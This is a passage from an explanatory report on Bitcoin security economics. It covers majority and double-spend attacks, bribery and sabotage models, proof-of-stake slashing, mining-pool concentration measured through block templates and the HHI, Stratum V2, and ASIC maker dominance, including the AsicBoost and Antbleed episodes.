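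Suppose a payment is worth $1 million, each attack costs $225,000, and each attack lowers the payment's value by $50,000. After 15 attacks, the coins are worth $250,000 and it is the exchange's turn. That is more than a counterattack costs, so the exchange fights back. The coins are then worth $200,000, which is less than another attack would cost, so the attacker quits. The attacker can foresee that its eighth attack, the 15th in the series, would provoke a counterattack that it could not profitably answer, so it would not launch that one. The same reasoning applies to its seventh attack, and so on back to the first, so the attacker never attacks and the exchange never has to pay for a counterattack.

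The result holds only if the victim is the last one for whom fighting is worthwhile. That is true in this example, and Moroz and colleagues show that it is always true if the victim's loss of reputation is larger than the value the payment loses with each attack, here $50,000.

This works only if a victim can assemble a majority of the hashrate at short notice. Budish objects that every large user of Bitcoin would have to be ready to do so. The victim would also have to rent from the same market as the attacker, and for Bitcoin that market is far too small. Moroz and colleagues acknowledge that the software for a counterattack has to be ready in advance, although they found signs that somebody had already tried a counterattack on Bitcoin Gold. They also point out that an attacker who robs several exchanges at once has more at stake than any one exchange and might outlast each of them.

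*ADESS* (Aronoff and Ardis, 2023), a later paper co-written by one of the model's creators, describes the model more cautiously. It treats attacker and victim as equals and finds that the war of attrition can end in a range of ways, so Bitcoin's rules, on their own, neither encourage double spends nor deter them. The no-attack result therefore depends heavily on the victim having more to lose by giving up than the attacker does.

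### Attackers who already mine

The attackers described so far came from outside and had to bring more hashrate than the whole existing network. A miner who already has machines on the network needs to add far less, because moving them to a secret chain also takes their hashrate away from the public one. A miner with just over half of the existing hashrate needs no new machines.

Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, find that a majority miner can earn more by attacking than by mining honestly, even without stealing anything. Suppose a miner has 60 percent of the hashrate. In the time the network would normally find ten blocks, this miner finds six, whether it mines honestly or in secret. Honest mining leaves some of the best-paying transactions to the other miners' four blocks, but on a secret chain the attacker can fill its six blocks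 with the highest-fee transactions that users have submitted. When it publishes the chain, the other miners' blocks become orphans. The attacker has spent the same on electricity and found the same number of blocks but collected more in fees, so the net cost of the attack is negative.

A miner with somewhat less than half the mining power can do the same if it adds outside machines that don't cost too much. Gans and Halaburda show that a miner of any size can profit if it can rent machines from other miners for slightly more than those miners would have earned. The attacks can be short, which makes them harder to notice. Like selfish mining, they may also drive out small miners.

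The extra profit depends on three assumptions. The first is that blocks are full, because otherwise users have no reason to offer high fees. The second is that new miners don't join quickly. The public chain slows down during the attack and its fees rise, so newcomers attracted by those fees could bring it back to full speed. The third is that the coin's price stays the same.

The last assumption has to hold almost exactly. According to Moroz and colleagues, fees added only about 0.5 to 2.5 percent to the newly created coins in each Bitcoin block in February 2020. An attacker that doubled fees from the top of that range would raise its income by about 2.4 percent, and a fall of the same size in the coin's price would cancel the gain, before counting any loss on the machines. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years, and the argument becomes stronger as fees replace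 them in miners' income.

### Bribing small miners

An attacker could also pay existing miners to take part. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that even if a successful attack would destroy the currency, the attacker can pay miners much less than all the future earnings they would lose, because a small miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds.

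If a successful attack would cost a miner $10 million in future income, and the miner's participation raises the chance of success by one percentage point, joining costs the miner an expected $100,000, while most of the damage it helps cause falls on others. A bribe slightly above $100,000 is therefore enough, plus compensation for the block payments the miner gives up in the meantime.

Splitting the miners into smaller ones lowers the total cost of bribing them even further. A miner half as large has half as much to lose and about half as much influence on the outcome, so the bribe it requires falls to about a quarter. The attacker has to bribe twice as many miners, so the total falls by about half. If everyone believes the attack will succeed regardless, the bribe needed falls almost to zero.

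Newman calculated the cost of bribing miners to rewrite about a day of Bitcoin's history, with bribes that change from block to block. The calculation assumes that miners with at most 5 percent of the hashrate each hold 60 percent in total and will accept the bribes, and that every miner would lose about three years of income if the attack succeeded. The expected cost is 1,942 block rewards, or about $310 million in 2023. Paying miners in full for the lost income would cost roughly 80 times as much. If miners with at most 3 percent each held 80 percent of the hashrate, the expected cost would fall to about $33 million.

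These averages hold only if the attack goes smoothly. Bribes are most expensive when the outcome is in doubt, because each miner's choice matters more then. In the worst case, the $310 million attack could cost $60 billion. Miners would also have to believe that a stranger would keep paying them, in a currency that the attack would not destroy. Newman notes that mining companies keep secret who controls how much hashrate, so the assumed shares are guesses.

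The attacker could recruit miners by running an ordinary pool with low fees and switching its members to the secret chain when the attack begins. It could also bribe the operator of an existing pool. An operator who keeps 1 percent of the pool's earnings bears only 1 percent of its losses, so in Newman's model bribing the operator costs the same as bribing a miner one hundredth of the pool's size.

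If Newman is right, no distribution of hashrate is safe against every kind of attacker. A miner with a majority can attack alone but suffers much of the damage. When hashrate is spread across thousands of small miners, none can attack alone, but an outsider can bribe them cheaply because each has little reason to refuse. The model leaves out ideology, loyalty and fear of prosecution, which could still make them refuse.

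### Sabotage

The stock cost deters only attackers who want the currency to survive. In 2013, Kroll, Davey and Felten described an attacker whose goal is the price collapse that deters others. They named the attack after Goldfinger, the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own will be worth more. The attacker might be a government that wants to destroy a currency it cannot control, or a speculator who has bet on the currency's fall.

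Traders usually bet against a coin by selling it short, which means selling borrowed coins and buying them back later at a lower price, or by using a futures contract with the same effect. Budish reports that open Bitcoin futures were worth about $9 billion on the Chicago exchange CME in April 2024, and about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. In June 2018, the contracts on the regulated Chicago exchanges were worth about $160 million. A larger futures market lets a saboteur profit more from an attack without raising the attack's cost.

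Newman describes combining a bet against Bitcoin with a double spend. The attacker buys some bitcoins, sells the same number short, and then sells the coins it bought. It reverses that last sale by rewriting the ledger, uses the recovered coins to close the short position, and keeps the proceeds of the short sale. If the attack fails, the attacker still has an ordinary short position.

A counterattack wouldn't deter such an attacker either. The model by Moroz and colleagues assumes that both sides are fighting over the payment, but a saboteur profits from the fall in price even if the victim gets the coins back. Newman points out that the victim may not bother to fight for coins that have lost most of their value.

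Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, estimated in 2025 that an attacker could take over Bitcoin for a week for about $6 billion. The attacker would spend nearly all of the money on machines and data centers and a small part on electricity, then recover it by betting against Bitcoin in the futures market.

The estimate is of the same order as Budish's $12.5 billion for the network's machines, and both use ordinary market prices. But nobody can buy millions of specialized machines at those prices. Only a few manufacturers make them, and such a large order would raise prices and attract attention. Honest miners would also keep adding machines during the months before delivery.

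The attacker would also have trouble betting against Bitcoin on the scale required. If the attack halved Bitcoin's price, earning back $6 billion would take a $12 billion short position, equal to half of all the futures open on the major cryptocurrency exchanges in April 2024. Other traders would have to take the opposite side, and the exchanges would demand collateral and could refuse to pay out after an obvious attack. Newman expects that organizing such an attack would probably count as market manipulation in the United States. These objections apply mainly to attackers who want to make money, because a government that only wanted to get rid of Bitcoin would not need futures.

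The $6 billion figure may be too high in one respect, because the attacker would collect a week of block payments and could resell the machines if the currency survived. But the more the machines are worth afterward, the less the attacker has probably earned from its bet against the currency.

### Can the software punish only the attacker?

Bitcoin's users could punish a majority attacker by changing the puzzle so that the attacker's machines become worthless, but this would also ruin the honest miners, and it can work only once. Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out in 2016 that the attacker can return after the change with machines that users can no longer make worthless. Budish notes that an attack then costs only what it takes to rent and run the machines while it lasts.

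A better system would make attackers lose some of their own property without harming honest participants. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when any system open to anonymous participants can do this for every attack that creates two conflicting histories. The answer depends on how reliably messages travel and on whether honest participants stay online.

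Bitcoin cannot single out an attacker with half or more of the resources for punishment. Its miners may come and go as they please, and Budish and colleagues prove that no system that allows this can identify such an attacker, even if every message arrives on time. Suppose the participants are split into two equal groups, one of attackers and one of honest participants. The attackers ignore the honest group and build their own history as if they were alone. The honest group hears nothing from them and also carries on, because it must keep working when others go offline. Later the attackers publish their history. Someone who joins at this point sees two groups that behaved in the same way, so any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

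The next result covers systems in which honest participants are always online but messages can be delayed for an unknown length of time. In such systems, an attacker needs only a third of the resources to escape punishment. It can show two groups of participants conflicting histories, then sell everything it owns before the groups can compare what they were shown.

Targeted punishment becomes possible if honest participants stay online and there is a known limit on delays. Budish and colleagues construct a system that achieves it against any attacker with less than two thirds of the resources. It uses proof-of-stake, in which participants lock up coins instead of running machines and vote on blocks in proportion to their coins. A block needs votes from the holders of two thirds of all locked coins. If two conflicting blocks pass, the holders of at least a third of the coins must have voted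 for both, and their signatures prove who they are. The system then destroys their coins. Participants must wait to withdraw their coins, so the attacker cannot sell them before others discover the conflict.

Ethereum, which switched from proof-of-work to proof-of-stake in 2022, destroys coins in this way. Mining machines exist outside the ledger, so software can't confiscate them. Aronoff and Ardis propose a different penalty for mining: a chain that a node first sees suspiciously late must grow faster than the competing chain before the node accepts it, which forces the attacker to keep adding hashrate. A node can apply this rule only if it was online to see which chain came first.

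The limit is two thirds because honest participants must be able to agree on the punishment. An attacker with less than two thirds of the coins must expose at least a third of all coins to confiscation to prove its two conflicting histories. It then has less than a third left that isn't implicated, so honest participants hold a majority of the remaining coins. An attacker with two thirds or more can approve its own withdrawals before anyone confiscates its coins. Budish compares this to controlling the courts, and expects that victims would turn to the actual legal system if enough money were at stake.

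## How concentrated mining pools are, and how that is measured

In one week of early October 2026, Bitcoin's largest pool, Foundry, found 27 percent of the blocks. A group of pools that appear to share block templates found 32 percent. Pool operators mostly direct machines that belong to other people, so neither figure is the attacker's share that the models start from. Measured concentration depends on whether pools, groups of pools or machine owners are counted as the miners.

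### Why miners join pools

Bitcoin produces about 52,560 blocks a year. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put the whole network at about 960 quintillion hashes per second in early October 2026. An owner with 100 machines that each compute 200 trillion hashes per second would have 0.002 percent of that hashrate and could expect to mine 1.1 blocks a year. With bitcoin at $85,930, a block paid about $270,000, so the owner's income would average roughly $300,000 a year.

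The number of blocks found can differ widely from the average because of luck. It follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of finding none in a year is $e^{-1.1}$, or 33 percent. The chance of finding none in any one month is 91 percent, and the miner still has to pay for that month's electricity.

A Poisson count with average $\lambda$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ of the average. A miner who joins a pool and takes a proportional share of every block the pool finds earns the same average income, minus a small fee, but that income varies less.

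| Where the owner mines | Blocks expected per month | Standard deviation of monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.09 | 333% of the average |
| Pool with 1% of hashrate | 43 | 15% |
| Pool with 10% | 432 | 5% |
| Pool with 30% | 1,296 | 3% |

Miners get nearly all of the benefit of steadier income by joining a pool of any reasonable size. Moving from a pool with 10 percent of mining power to one with 30 percent hardly matters to a miner, so the wish for steady income explains why pools exist but not why a few are so large.

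A pool's size matters more to its operator than to its members. Many pools now use a scheme called full pay-per-share, in which the operator pays members a fixed amount for each near-solution whether or not the pool finds a block. The operator therefore bears all the risk of bad luck, and a small operator needs large reserves to survive a bad month. That may be one reason for a small pool to distribute a larger pool's work to its members instead of running its own operation.

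### Why a few become large

Cong, He and Li, in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021), argued that miners can share risk without all joining a single pool, because a miner who spreads machines over several pools can get the same steady income as from one giant pool. In their model, larger pools charge higher fees and therefore grow more slowly than small ones. They found the same pattern in data on real pools.

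Differences in cost push the other way. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, studied miners who are large enough to affect the whole network. Suppose miner $i$ runs $x_i$ of the network's hashrate $N$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit, and each block pays $p$. The miner's expected profit per block is

$$p\,\frac{x_i}{N} - c_i x_i$$

Another machine increases the miner's share, but it also increases $N$, so the miner's existing machines earn less. The miner stops expanding when the two effects balance, which happens at a share of

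$$s_i = 1 - \frac{c_i N}{p}$$

A miner stays in business only if $c_i N/p$ is below 1. For a competitor whose costs are 20 percent lower, the same fraction is below 0.8, so that competitor must have more than 20 percent of all hashrate. A modest advantage in electricity prices is therefore enough to produce a very large miner. This result assumes that the lower-cost miner can keep expanding at the same cost, which limited power at real sites eventually prevents. It also applies only to owners of machines, since a pool operator can grow without buying any.

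Pools also grow through business ties. According to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*, Foundry has close relationships with North American miners and the companies that host their machines. AntPool belongs to the chip maker Bitmain and is the default choice for many of Bitmain's partners. ViaBTC is strong in Russia. Luxor, which produced the ranking, runs one of the pools in it.

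### Reading the name on a block

The first transaction in every block, called the coinbase transaction (unrelated to the exchange Coinbase), pays the reward to whoever found the block. Pools usually write their name in this transaction, for example "/F2Pool/", and often reuse the same payment addresses. Analysts match the names and addresses against a public list and count each pool's blocks. Naming is voluntary, so a pool can leave its name out or write a different one.

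A pool that finds $x$ of $n$ blocks has an estimated $x/n$ share of the hashrate. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025) explains that counting blocks over a short period gives a noisy estimate, while a long period can miss real changes. For a pool with 30 percent of the hashrate, the margin of error (two standard deviations) is about 8 percentage points over one day, 3 points over a week and 1.4 points over a month.

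Headlines about pool rankings often ignore luck. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain-Tied Antpool Overtakes Foundry USA in Bitcoin Blocks Mined* (2023) reported that AntPool had become the largest pool in November 2023, with 1,219 blocks to Foundry's 1,216. Luck alone would typically separate two equal pools by about 50 blocks in a month, so these counts show only that the pools were about the same size.

Counting blocks can also miss hashrate that was running normally. Over about 20 hours in September 2025, Foundry found only 20 of the 113 blocks in the accepted chain, or 18 percent, compared with its usual 29 percent. Some smaller currencies accept Bitcoin's hashing as work on their own chains and keep a copy of the Bitcoin block header as evidence. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) searched those copies and found 20 more Foundry solutions from the same hours, which apparently never reached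 the Bitcoin network. Counting these, Foundry found 40 of 133 solutions, or 30 percent. The likely cause was a fault in how the pool submitted its blocks, which cost it about 47 bitcoins. Nobody seems to have discussed the incident publicly before the monitor found it in 2026.

### Pools that pass on another pool's work

A proxy pool sends its members another pool's block templates. Its blocks carry its own label, so the ledger doesn't show that the other pool chose the transactions. Detecting this requires examining the work that pools send to their members, which anyone can receive by connecting as a miner.

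For *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, the pseudonymous developer b10c (2024) recorded 690,000 of these jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024. A job contains a series of hashes called Merkle branches rather than a list of transactions, since the branches are all a miner needs to build the block header. The first branch covers one transaction, the second two, the third four, and so on, so a template with thousands of transactions needs only 12 or 13 branches. If one transaction is missing or out of order, the branch that covers it no longer matches.

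Since the last branch covers about half of the transactions, b10c gave it a weight of one half, the branch before it a quarter, and so on. For two jobs $A$ and $B$ with $l$ branches, the similarity score is

$$\sum_{i\,:\,A_i = B_i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{1+l-i}$$

If the first seven of ten branches match, the score is only about 12.5 percent, because those seven cover a small part of the block.

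Two pools that build their own templates with standard software should have a low score, because their nodes receive new transactions at slightly different times. Ocean and CKPool, which b10c used as a baseline, scored 1 percent. AntPool and Poolin scored 99 percent, and AntPool and BTC.com 98 percent. Braiins and Ultimus scored 89 percent, but Braiins and AntPool scored 32 percent. Scores in that middle range could come from separate but connected nodes that prioritize the same transactions.

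Nine pools showed some link of this kind, and together they had found 37.6 percent of the previous month's blocks, while Foundry had found 31.3 percent. The links can change quickly. On August 23, 2024, Binance Pool switched from SpiderPool's templates to those of AntPool, Poolin and BTC.com.

A shared bug provided further evidence. On December 6, 2024, AntPool and ViaBTC found competing blocks, and within a second or so AntPool, Poolin, Binance Pool, Braiins and Ultimus all sent out jobs that claimed about 3.28 new bitcoins when the rules allowed 3.125. The amounts from AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool matched to the eighth decimal place. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) reports three similar cases over the next three months. In the last, pools that made up a large part of the network spent about 35 seconds trying to mine a block that every node would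 have rejected.

In that last case the jobs also built on a block that nobody else had seen, and the developer who first noticed them wondered whether this was a failed attempt at selfish mining. b10c thought a bug was more likely, because AntPool's blocks had spread through the network normally in the December cases. The episode supports Bahack's doubt that an open pool could keep a chain secret, since every job identifies the block it builds on.

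It remains uncertain whether the linked pools are a single actor. In 2024 b10c wrote that no one had proved a single entity was behind them, but in 2025, after the shared bug, concluded that one operator ran them. Their more recent behavior looks less uniform. *F2Pool mines two blocks at height 956337* (2026) records that when F2Pool produced two competing blocks in July 2026, Poolin, Ultimus, Binance Pool and CloverPool (the new name of BTC.com) switched from one to the other after about seven seconds, but AntPool did not. The group also split in August, and in *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026), b10c suspected that Poolin and AntPool were getting templates from different but connected nodes. This is weak evidence of independence, because one company can run several nodes.

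### Shares from 2017 to late 2026

b10c (2025), in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, added up the shares of the largest pools over eight years. The last two rows of the table use Hashrate Index's count of 1,008 blocks in early October 2026.

| Period | How proxies are counted | Two largest | Six largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Separately | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019 to 2022 | Separately | about 35% | about 75% |
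| December 2023 | Separately | over 55% | 90% |
| 2023 to early 2025 | With AntPool | 60–70% | 96–99% |
| October 2026 | Separately | 48% | 85% |
| October 2026 | With AntPool | 58% | 95% |

Mining was least concentrated in May 2017. Foundry found its first blocks at the end of 2020, and its share grew to about 17 percent a year later and 30 percent in January 2023. In April 2025, Foundry had 30 percent, AntPool 19, ViaBTC 14.5, F2Pool 10 and MARA Pool 5. AntPool and its presumed proxies together had about 40 percent in 2023 and the first half of 2024, although b10c warns that the 2023 figure may be too high because nobody knows when each pool joined. By April 2025 the group had a little over 30 percent, as did Foundry, and six producers made the templates for more than 95 percent of all blocks.

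In the October 2026 count, Foundry has 26.6 percent, AntPool 21.0, F2Pool 16.4, ViaBTC 9.8 and SpiderPool 7.0. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists probable AntPool proxies, and adding those that appear in the count brings AntPool to 31.8 percent. The pools' ranking has changed since 2025, but about six template producers still account for 95 percent of blocks.

A leading pool can lose most of its share within a few years. AntPool, F2Pool and Poolin were the three leading pools before China's crackdown in 2021, according to The Block's *How China's crackdown has shaken up the bitcoin mining pool market share*. By September 2024, Poolin had 0.4 percent of blocks and was distributing AntPool's block templates. It filed for bankruptcy protection in 2026, according to 吴说区块链's July mining news summary, *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026).

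Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, announced in October 2026 that it would disconnect its pool's miners on November 10. 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026) reported the day before the deadline that the pool had found one of the previous week's roughly 925 blocks. Its hashrate had fallen by 65 percent between December 2025 and October, to about 9.2 quintillion hashes per second. At that rate, it should have found about nine blocks in a week, so most of the remaining members had probably left by then. They could change pools without switching off their machines, just by pointing them at a different server. Their hashrate may well end up with Foundry, AntPool or F2Pool.

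### One number for the whole market

Economists often summarize concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. It runs from near 0, for a market of countless tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. For the five largest pools in April 2025, the sum is

$$30^2 + 19^2 + 14.5^2 + 10^2 + 5^2 \approx 1{,}596$$

The remaining pools together had 21.5 percent, and none had more than 5 percent, so they add at most about 100 to the index. If AntPool and its proxies count as one pool with 31 percent, the index rises to about 2,200.

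The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so whether mining pools meet that definition depends on whether the proxies are separate firms. Older papers often use the 2010 guidelines, which set the line at 2,500, and neither figure exceeds that.

The October 2026 shares give almost the same result, with an index of 1,621 if every name is a separate pool and 2,154 if the presumed proxies belong to AntPool. SpiderPool, which has 7 percent of blocks, was one of the nine linked pools in b10c's 2024 study, but b10c left it out of the group in 2025 for lack of evidence. Including it would raise the index to about 2,600, nearly doubling the increase from grouping.

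The HHI is a poor guide to the danger of a majority attack, however. A network with one pool at 51 percent and 49 pools at 1 percent each scores 2,650. Three equal pools score 3,333, although none of them could carry out a majority attack alone. Regulators designed the index to judge competition, and it has no threshold at which a firm's share passes one half. A more useful measure for attacks is the smallest number of actors that together control more than half of the hashrate. In October 2026, that number was three when counted by pool name and two when counted by template producer.

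### Operators, custodians and owners

The party that holds a pool's money may not be the one that builds its templates. A researcher known as mononautical found transactions that spent block rewards from AntPool, Braiins, Binance Pool, SecPool and F2Pool together. Such a transaction requires the keys to every address it spends from, so a single custodian probably held the rewards of all five pools. Yet F2Pool runs its own nodes, and b10c found no similarity between F2Pool's templates and those of the other four. A shared custodian could delay or freeze payments to a large part of the industry, but holding the money does not let it choose which transactions go into blocks. If the five pools still shared a custodian in October 2026, it handled the rewards for 43 percent of blocks.

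Machine owners are harder to count, because a pool's blocks don't show whose machines found them. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) followed payments from the largest pools to their members. It estimated that the top 10 percent of miners controlled 90 percent of mining capacity, and that the top 0.1 percent, about 50 miners, controlled close to half.

Ownership was therefore very unequal, but it still took about 50 owners to make a majority, compared with two or three pool operators. The estimate is several years old. The true number of owners could be higher, because a payment address can belong to a company that hosts other people's machines, or lower, because one owner can use many addresses. The total number of miners is a poor guide to concentration, since Ovezik and colleagues found that in proof-of-work systems, the number of participants was not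 correlated with how evenly they shared control.

For an attack that lasts minutes, the operator's share is probably the better measure, since members have little time to notice and leave. Over weeks, the owners' choices matter more, as Binance Pool's decline shows. MARA Pool is an exception because it is a mining company's private pool and doesn't depend on outside members who could leave. b10c thinks some large American mining companies could leave Foundry and mine alone.

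### Filtering transactions without a majority

A pool operator of any size can leave a transaction out of its block templates. In January 2025, b10c's monitoring found fifteen transactions from US-sanctioned addresses that pools could have included in blocks but had not. After considering innocent explanations, b10c concluded that F2Pool might have started filtering such transactions again. Other pools included the transactions in later blocks.

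Pools that refuse to include a payment only delay it, unless they also orphan other miners' blocks. If F2Pool refused, at its October 2026 share, the average wait for a first confirmation would increase from 10 minutes to 12. If AntPool and all its presumed proxies refused, the wait would increase to just under 15 minutes. If the producers of 95 percent of blocks refused, it would average 200 minutes.

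Pools also use their control over templates in more ordinary ways. ViaBTC sells faster confirmation through its "transaction accelerator". AntPool, Braiins and other pools have at times put the same low-fee transactions at the top of their blocks. Ocean offers its members a template that excludes transactions carrying extra data.

### Returning the choice to miners

Most mining machines communicate with their pool through Stratum V1, in which the pool operator decides what goes into the block. Stratum V2, a newer protocol, lets the machine's owner run a node and build the block template, while the pool still combines the rewards and pays the members. Small miners can then keep their steady income without letting the operator choose the transactions in their blocks.

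On May 7, 2026, Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool, SpiderPool, MARA and two smaller participants joined the working group that develops the protocol. *Bitcoin mining pools with 75% of BTC hashrate join open standard* (2026) described this as an agreement to adopt the protocol and called it the biggest step toward decentralized mining in years. The 75 percent figure is the combined hashrate share of the pools that joined and does not measure how many miners build their own templates. D-Central's *Stratum V1 vs V2 Support Matrix* lists only one commercially available firmware, BraiinsOS+, that supports the new protocol directly. Machines running other firmware need a translation program to connect to a pool that uses it.

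Owners also need a reason to build their own templates, because running a node and choosing transactions takes work. A miner who earns the same either way may accept the pool's template. Ocean, a pool that lets members build their own, grew from less than 1 percent of blocks in April 2025 to 2.9 percent in October 2026. It also offers ready-made templates, so its share of blocks overstates how much hashrate works on templates that miners built themselves.

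## What the record shows about makers of mining chips

A miner that builds its own block templates still has to buy machines, and very few companies sell them for Bitcoin. The largest, the Chinese company Bitmain, has a bigger share of its market than any pool operator has of the hashrate. A maker can keep a technical advantage for its own mining, stay connected to machines it has sold, and decide who gets new models when they are scarce, though selling a machine does not let it choose which transactions go into a block.

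### From home computers to single-purpose chips

In 2009, people mined Bitcoin on the ordinary processors of personal computers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) describes the hardware that replaced them. By October 2010, miners had begun using graphics chips, which can try many nonces in parallel. In 2011, some moved on to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Makers announced the first ASICs in 2012, and Canaan launched its Avalon machine in January 2013, according to TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025). ASICs soon made the older machines obsolete. As they raised the network's hashrate, mining difficulty rose too, and the older machines no longer earned enough to pay for their electricity.

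The same thing happens to older ASICs. Miners rate machines in joules per terahash, the energy needed for a trillion hashes. Bitmain's S19 Pro, its best model around 2020, needs about 30, and the best machines of 2025 need about 12. TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026) reports that a petahash per second (a thousand terahashes per second) earned less than $40 a day at the end of 2025. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that much hashrate costs $36 a day on S19 Pros and about $14 on the newer machines. Publicly traded mining companies had begun to retire their S19s.

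A maker whose chip comes out a year late may therefore find few buyers. Makers also have to pay for the design and reserve production at a chip foundry before they sell anything. Many foundries could make the 130-nanometer features of the first ASICs, but very few can make the 3-nanometer features of the most advanced ones in 2024. Cambridge Judge Business School lists capital, technical expertise and access to foundries as the main barriers to new makers. TheEnergyMag adds that Chinese firms benefited from low production costs and from being close to the foundries.

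### How large Bitmain is

The Cambridge researchers asked 46 mining companies which makers' machines they were running on June 30, 2024. Bitmain's machines accounted for 82.0 percent of the companies' combined hashrate, MicroBT's for 15.0 percent, Canaan's for 2.1 percent and all other makers' for 0.9 percent. The HHI for these shares is about 6,950, more than three times the figure for mining pools even when AntPool and its presumed proxies are counted as one pool.

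These are shares of machines in use, so they are weak evidence of who is selling the most now. Three quarters of the mining activity in the wider survey was in the United States, and no hashrate data came from China. More recent figures come from people arguing for political action. Senator Elizabeth Warren put Bitmain's share at 90 percent in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick re Bitmain* (2026), citing a Bloomberg article from February 2025. The head of the Satoshi Action Fund, which supports a bill to promote American mining, said in March 2026 that 97 percent of the hardware behind America's hashrate came from China.

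Bitmain's lead was once smaller. CryptoNewz's *Competition Between Bitcoin Mining ASIC Manufacturers Is Heating Up*, which summarizes a report from around 2020, puts the market leader's share at 46 percent and Canaan's at 12. MicroBT had become a serious rival in 2019. If both estimates of Bitmain's share are roughly right, it nearly doubled in about four years, though they may not measure the same thing.

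### Keeping an advantage private

A maker that also mines can run a new model before it sells any. Until its customers have it too, the mining difficulty reflects older hardware, and the maker earns more per unit of electricity than anyone else. Several makers have been able to do this. In 2018, Bitmain was the dominant supplier of machines and the largest operator of mining pools, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Bitdeer, a maker that Bitmain spun off in 2021, had about 7 percent of global hashrate in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Bitdeer*. Neither fact shows that a maker held machines back from its customers, and outsiders can't easily find out when a maker first switched on a new model.

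The best-documented dispute over a private advantage concerns AsicBoost, a shortcut in the mining computation. Bitcoin's hash function processes its input in 64-byte chunks, so an 80-byte block header needs two. The second chunk contains the nonce, the time, the difficulty target and the last four bytes of the Merkle root, a hash that summarizes all the transactions in the block. Part of the work on each chunk depends only on that chunk. If a miner has several headers with different first chunks but the same second chunk, it can do this part of the work on the second chunk once and reuse the result for all of them.

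A miner can get such headers in two ways. In the overt form of AsicBoost, the miner changes the version number in the first chunk, which anyone can see in the finished block. In the covert form, the miner tries different arrangements of transactions until it finds several Merkle roots that end in the same four bytes, and the resulting block can look like any other.

Brave New Coin's *Covert attack on Bitcoin drives block size debate stagnation* put the gain at 20 to 30 percent more mining power and reported that a patent on the method was pending. On April 5, 2017, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a rule change to block the covert form. According to his message, as quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, the gain could be worth up to $100 million a year. The estimate assumes a miner with half of the hashrate, a 30 percent advantage and an industry that otherwise just breaks even. New coins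 were then worth roughly $740 million a year, so that miner would earn about $370 million. Breaking even means spending the same amount, and a 30 percent saving on it comes to about $110 million.

By Arnosti and Weinberg's reasoning about cost differences, a secret saving of this size could be enough to create a very large miner.

The dispute became political because of SegWit, a proposed upgrade awaiting miners' support. In a block with SegWit transactions, the first transaction contains an additional hash that covers all the block's transactions in order. Rearranging the other transactions changes this hash too, so the covert search requires much more computation. In *BIP proposal*, Maxwell (2017) described noticing that an explanation of how to block covert AsicBoost nearly described SegWit as well. Many people suspected that a chip maker had been resisting the upgrade to protect its secret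 efficiency gain.

Maxwell said that reverse engineering had found AsicBoost in a particular mining chip. Schildbach (2017), in *BIP proposal*, asked whether the details would be published. Mizrahi (2017), in *BIP proposal*, offered better evidence, writing that Bitmain had confirmed that its chips supported the method but denied using it on the live network. He added that nobody could check the denial, because covert use may leave no trace in the blocks. The capability is therefore established, but the secret use and the motive for resisting SegWit remain allegations. SegWit took effect in August 2017.

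Maxwell's proposal would not have affected the overt form. O'Connor (2017), in *BIP proposal*, pointed out that miners could still use it for the same power savings. The objection was mainly to the secrecy, since competitors can try to copy or license a method they can see.

### A shutdown switch in the firmware

Three weeks after Maxwell's message, an anonymous source showed reporters code in the firmware of Bitmain's Antminer machines that became known as Antbleed. According to IBTimes UK, the S9, T9 and R4 models contacted a Bitmain server every one to eleven minutes and sent their serial number, network address and hardware identifier. The server normally returned "true". If it returned "false", the machine stopped mining.

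Outsiders confirmed that the switch worked. Marek Palatinus, head of the hardware company SatoshiLabs, was among those who tested it, according to CoinDesk's *Antbleed*. Bitmain quickly released firmware without the code. It said the feature was unfinished and was meant to help customers recover stolen machines. The code is consistent with that explanation, and no shutdown through Antbleed is publicly known.

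The machines did not verify who sent the replies, so the risk did not depend only on Bitmain's intentions. The developer Peter Todd, quoted by CriptoNoticias, warned that anyone able to intercept the connection or redirect the server's web address could send the "false" reply. Todd estimated that 70 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate was vulnerable, while Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else's)* put the share at about half.

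The code could stop machines but not make them work on an attacker's chain. A shutdown can still give one miner a majority of the hashrate. If a miner has 30 percent and somebody switches off half of the network, leaving that miner's machines running, the miner then has 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 60 percent. The majority would last until the owners of the stopped machines got them running again.

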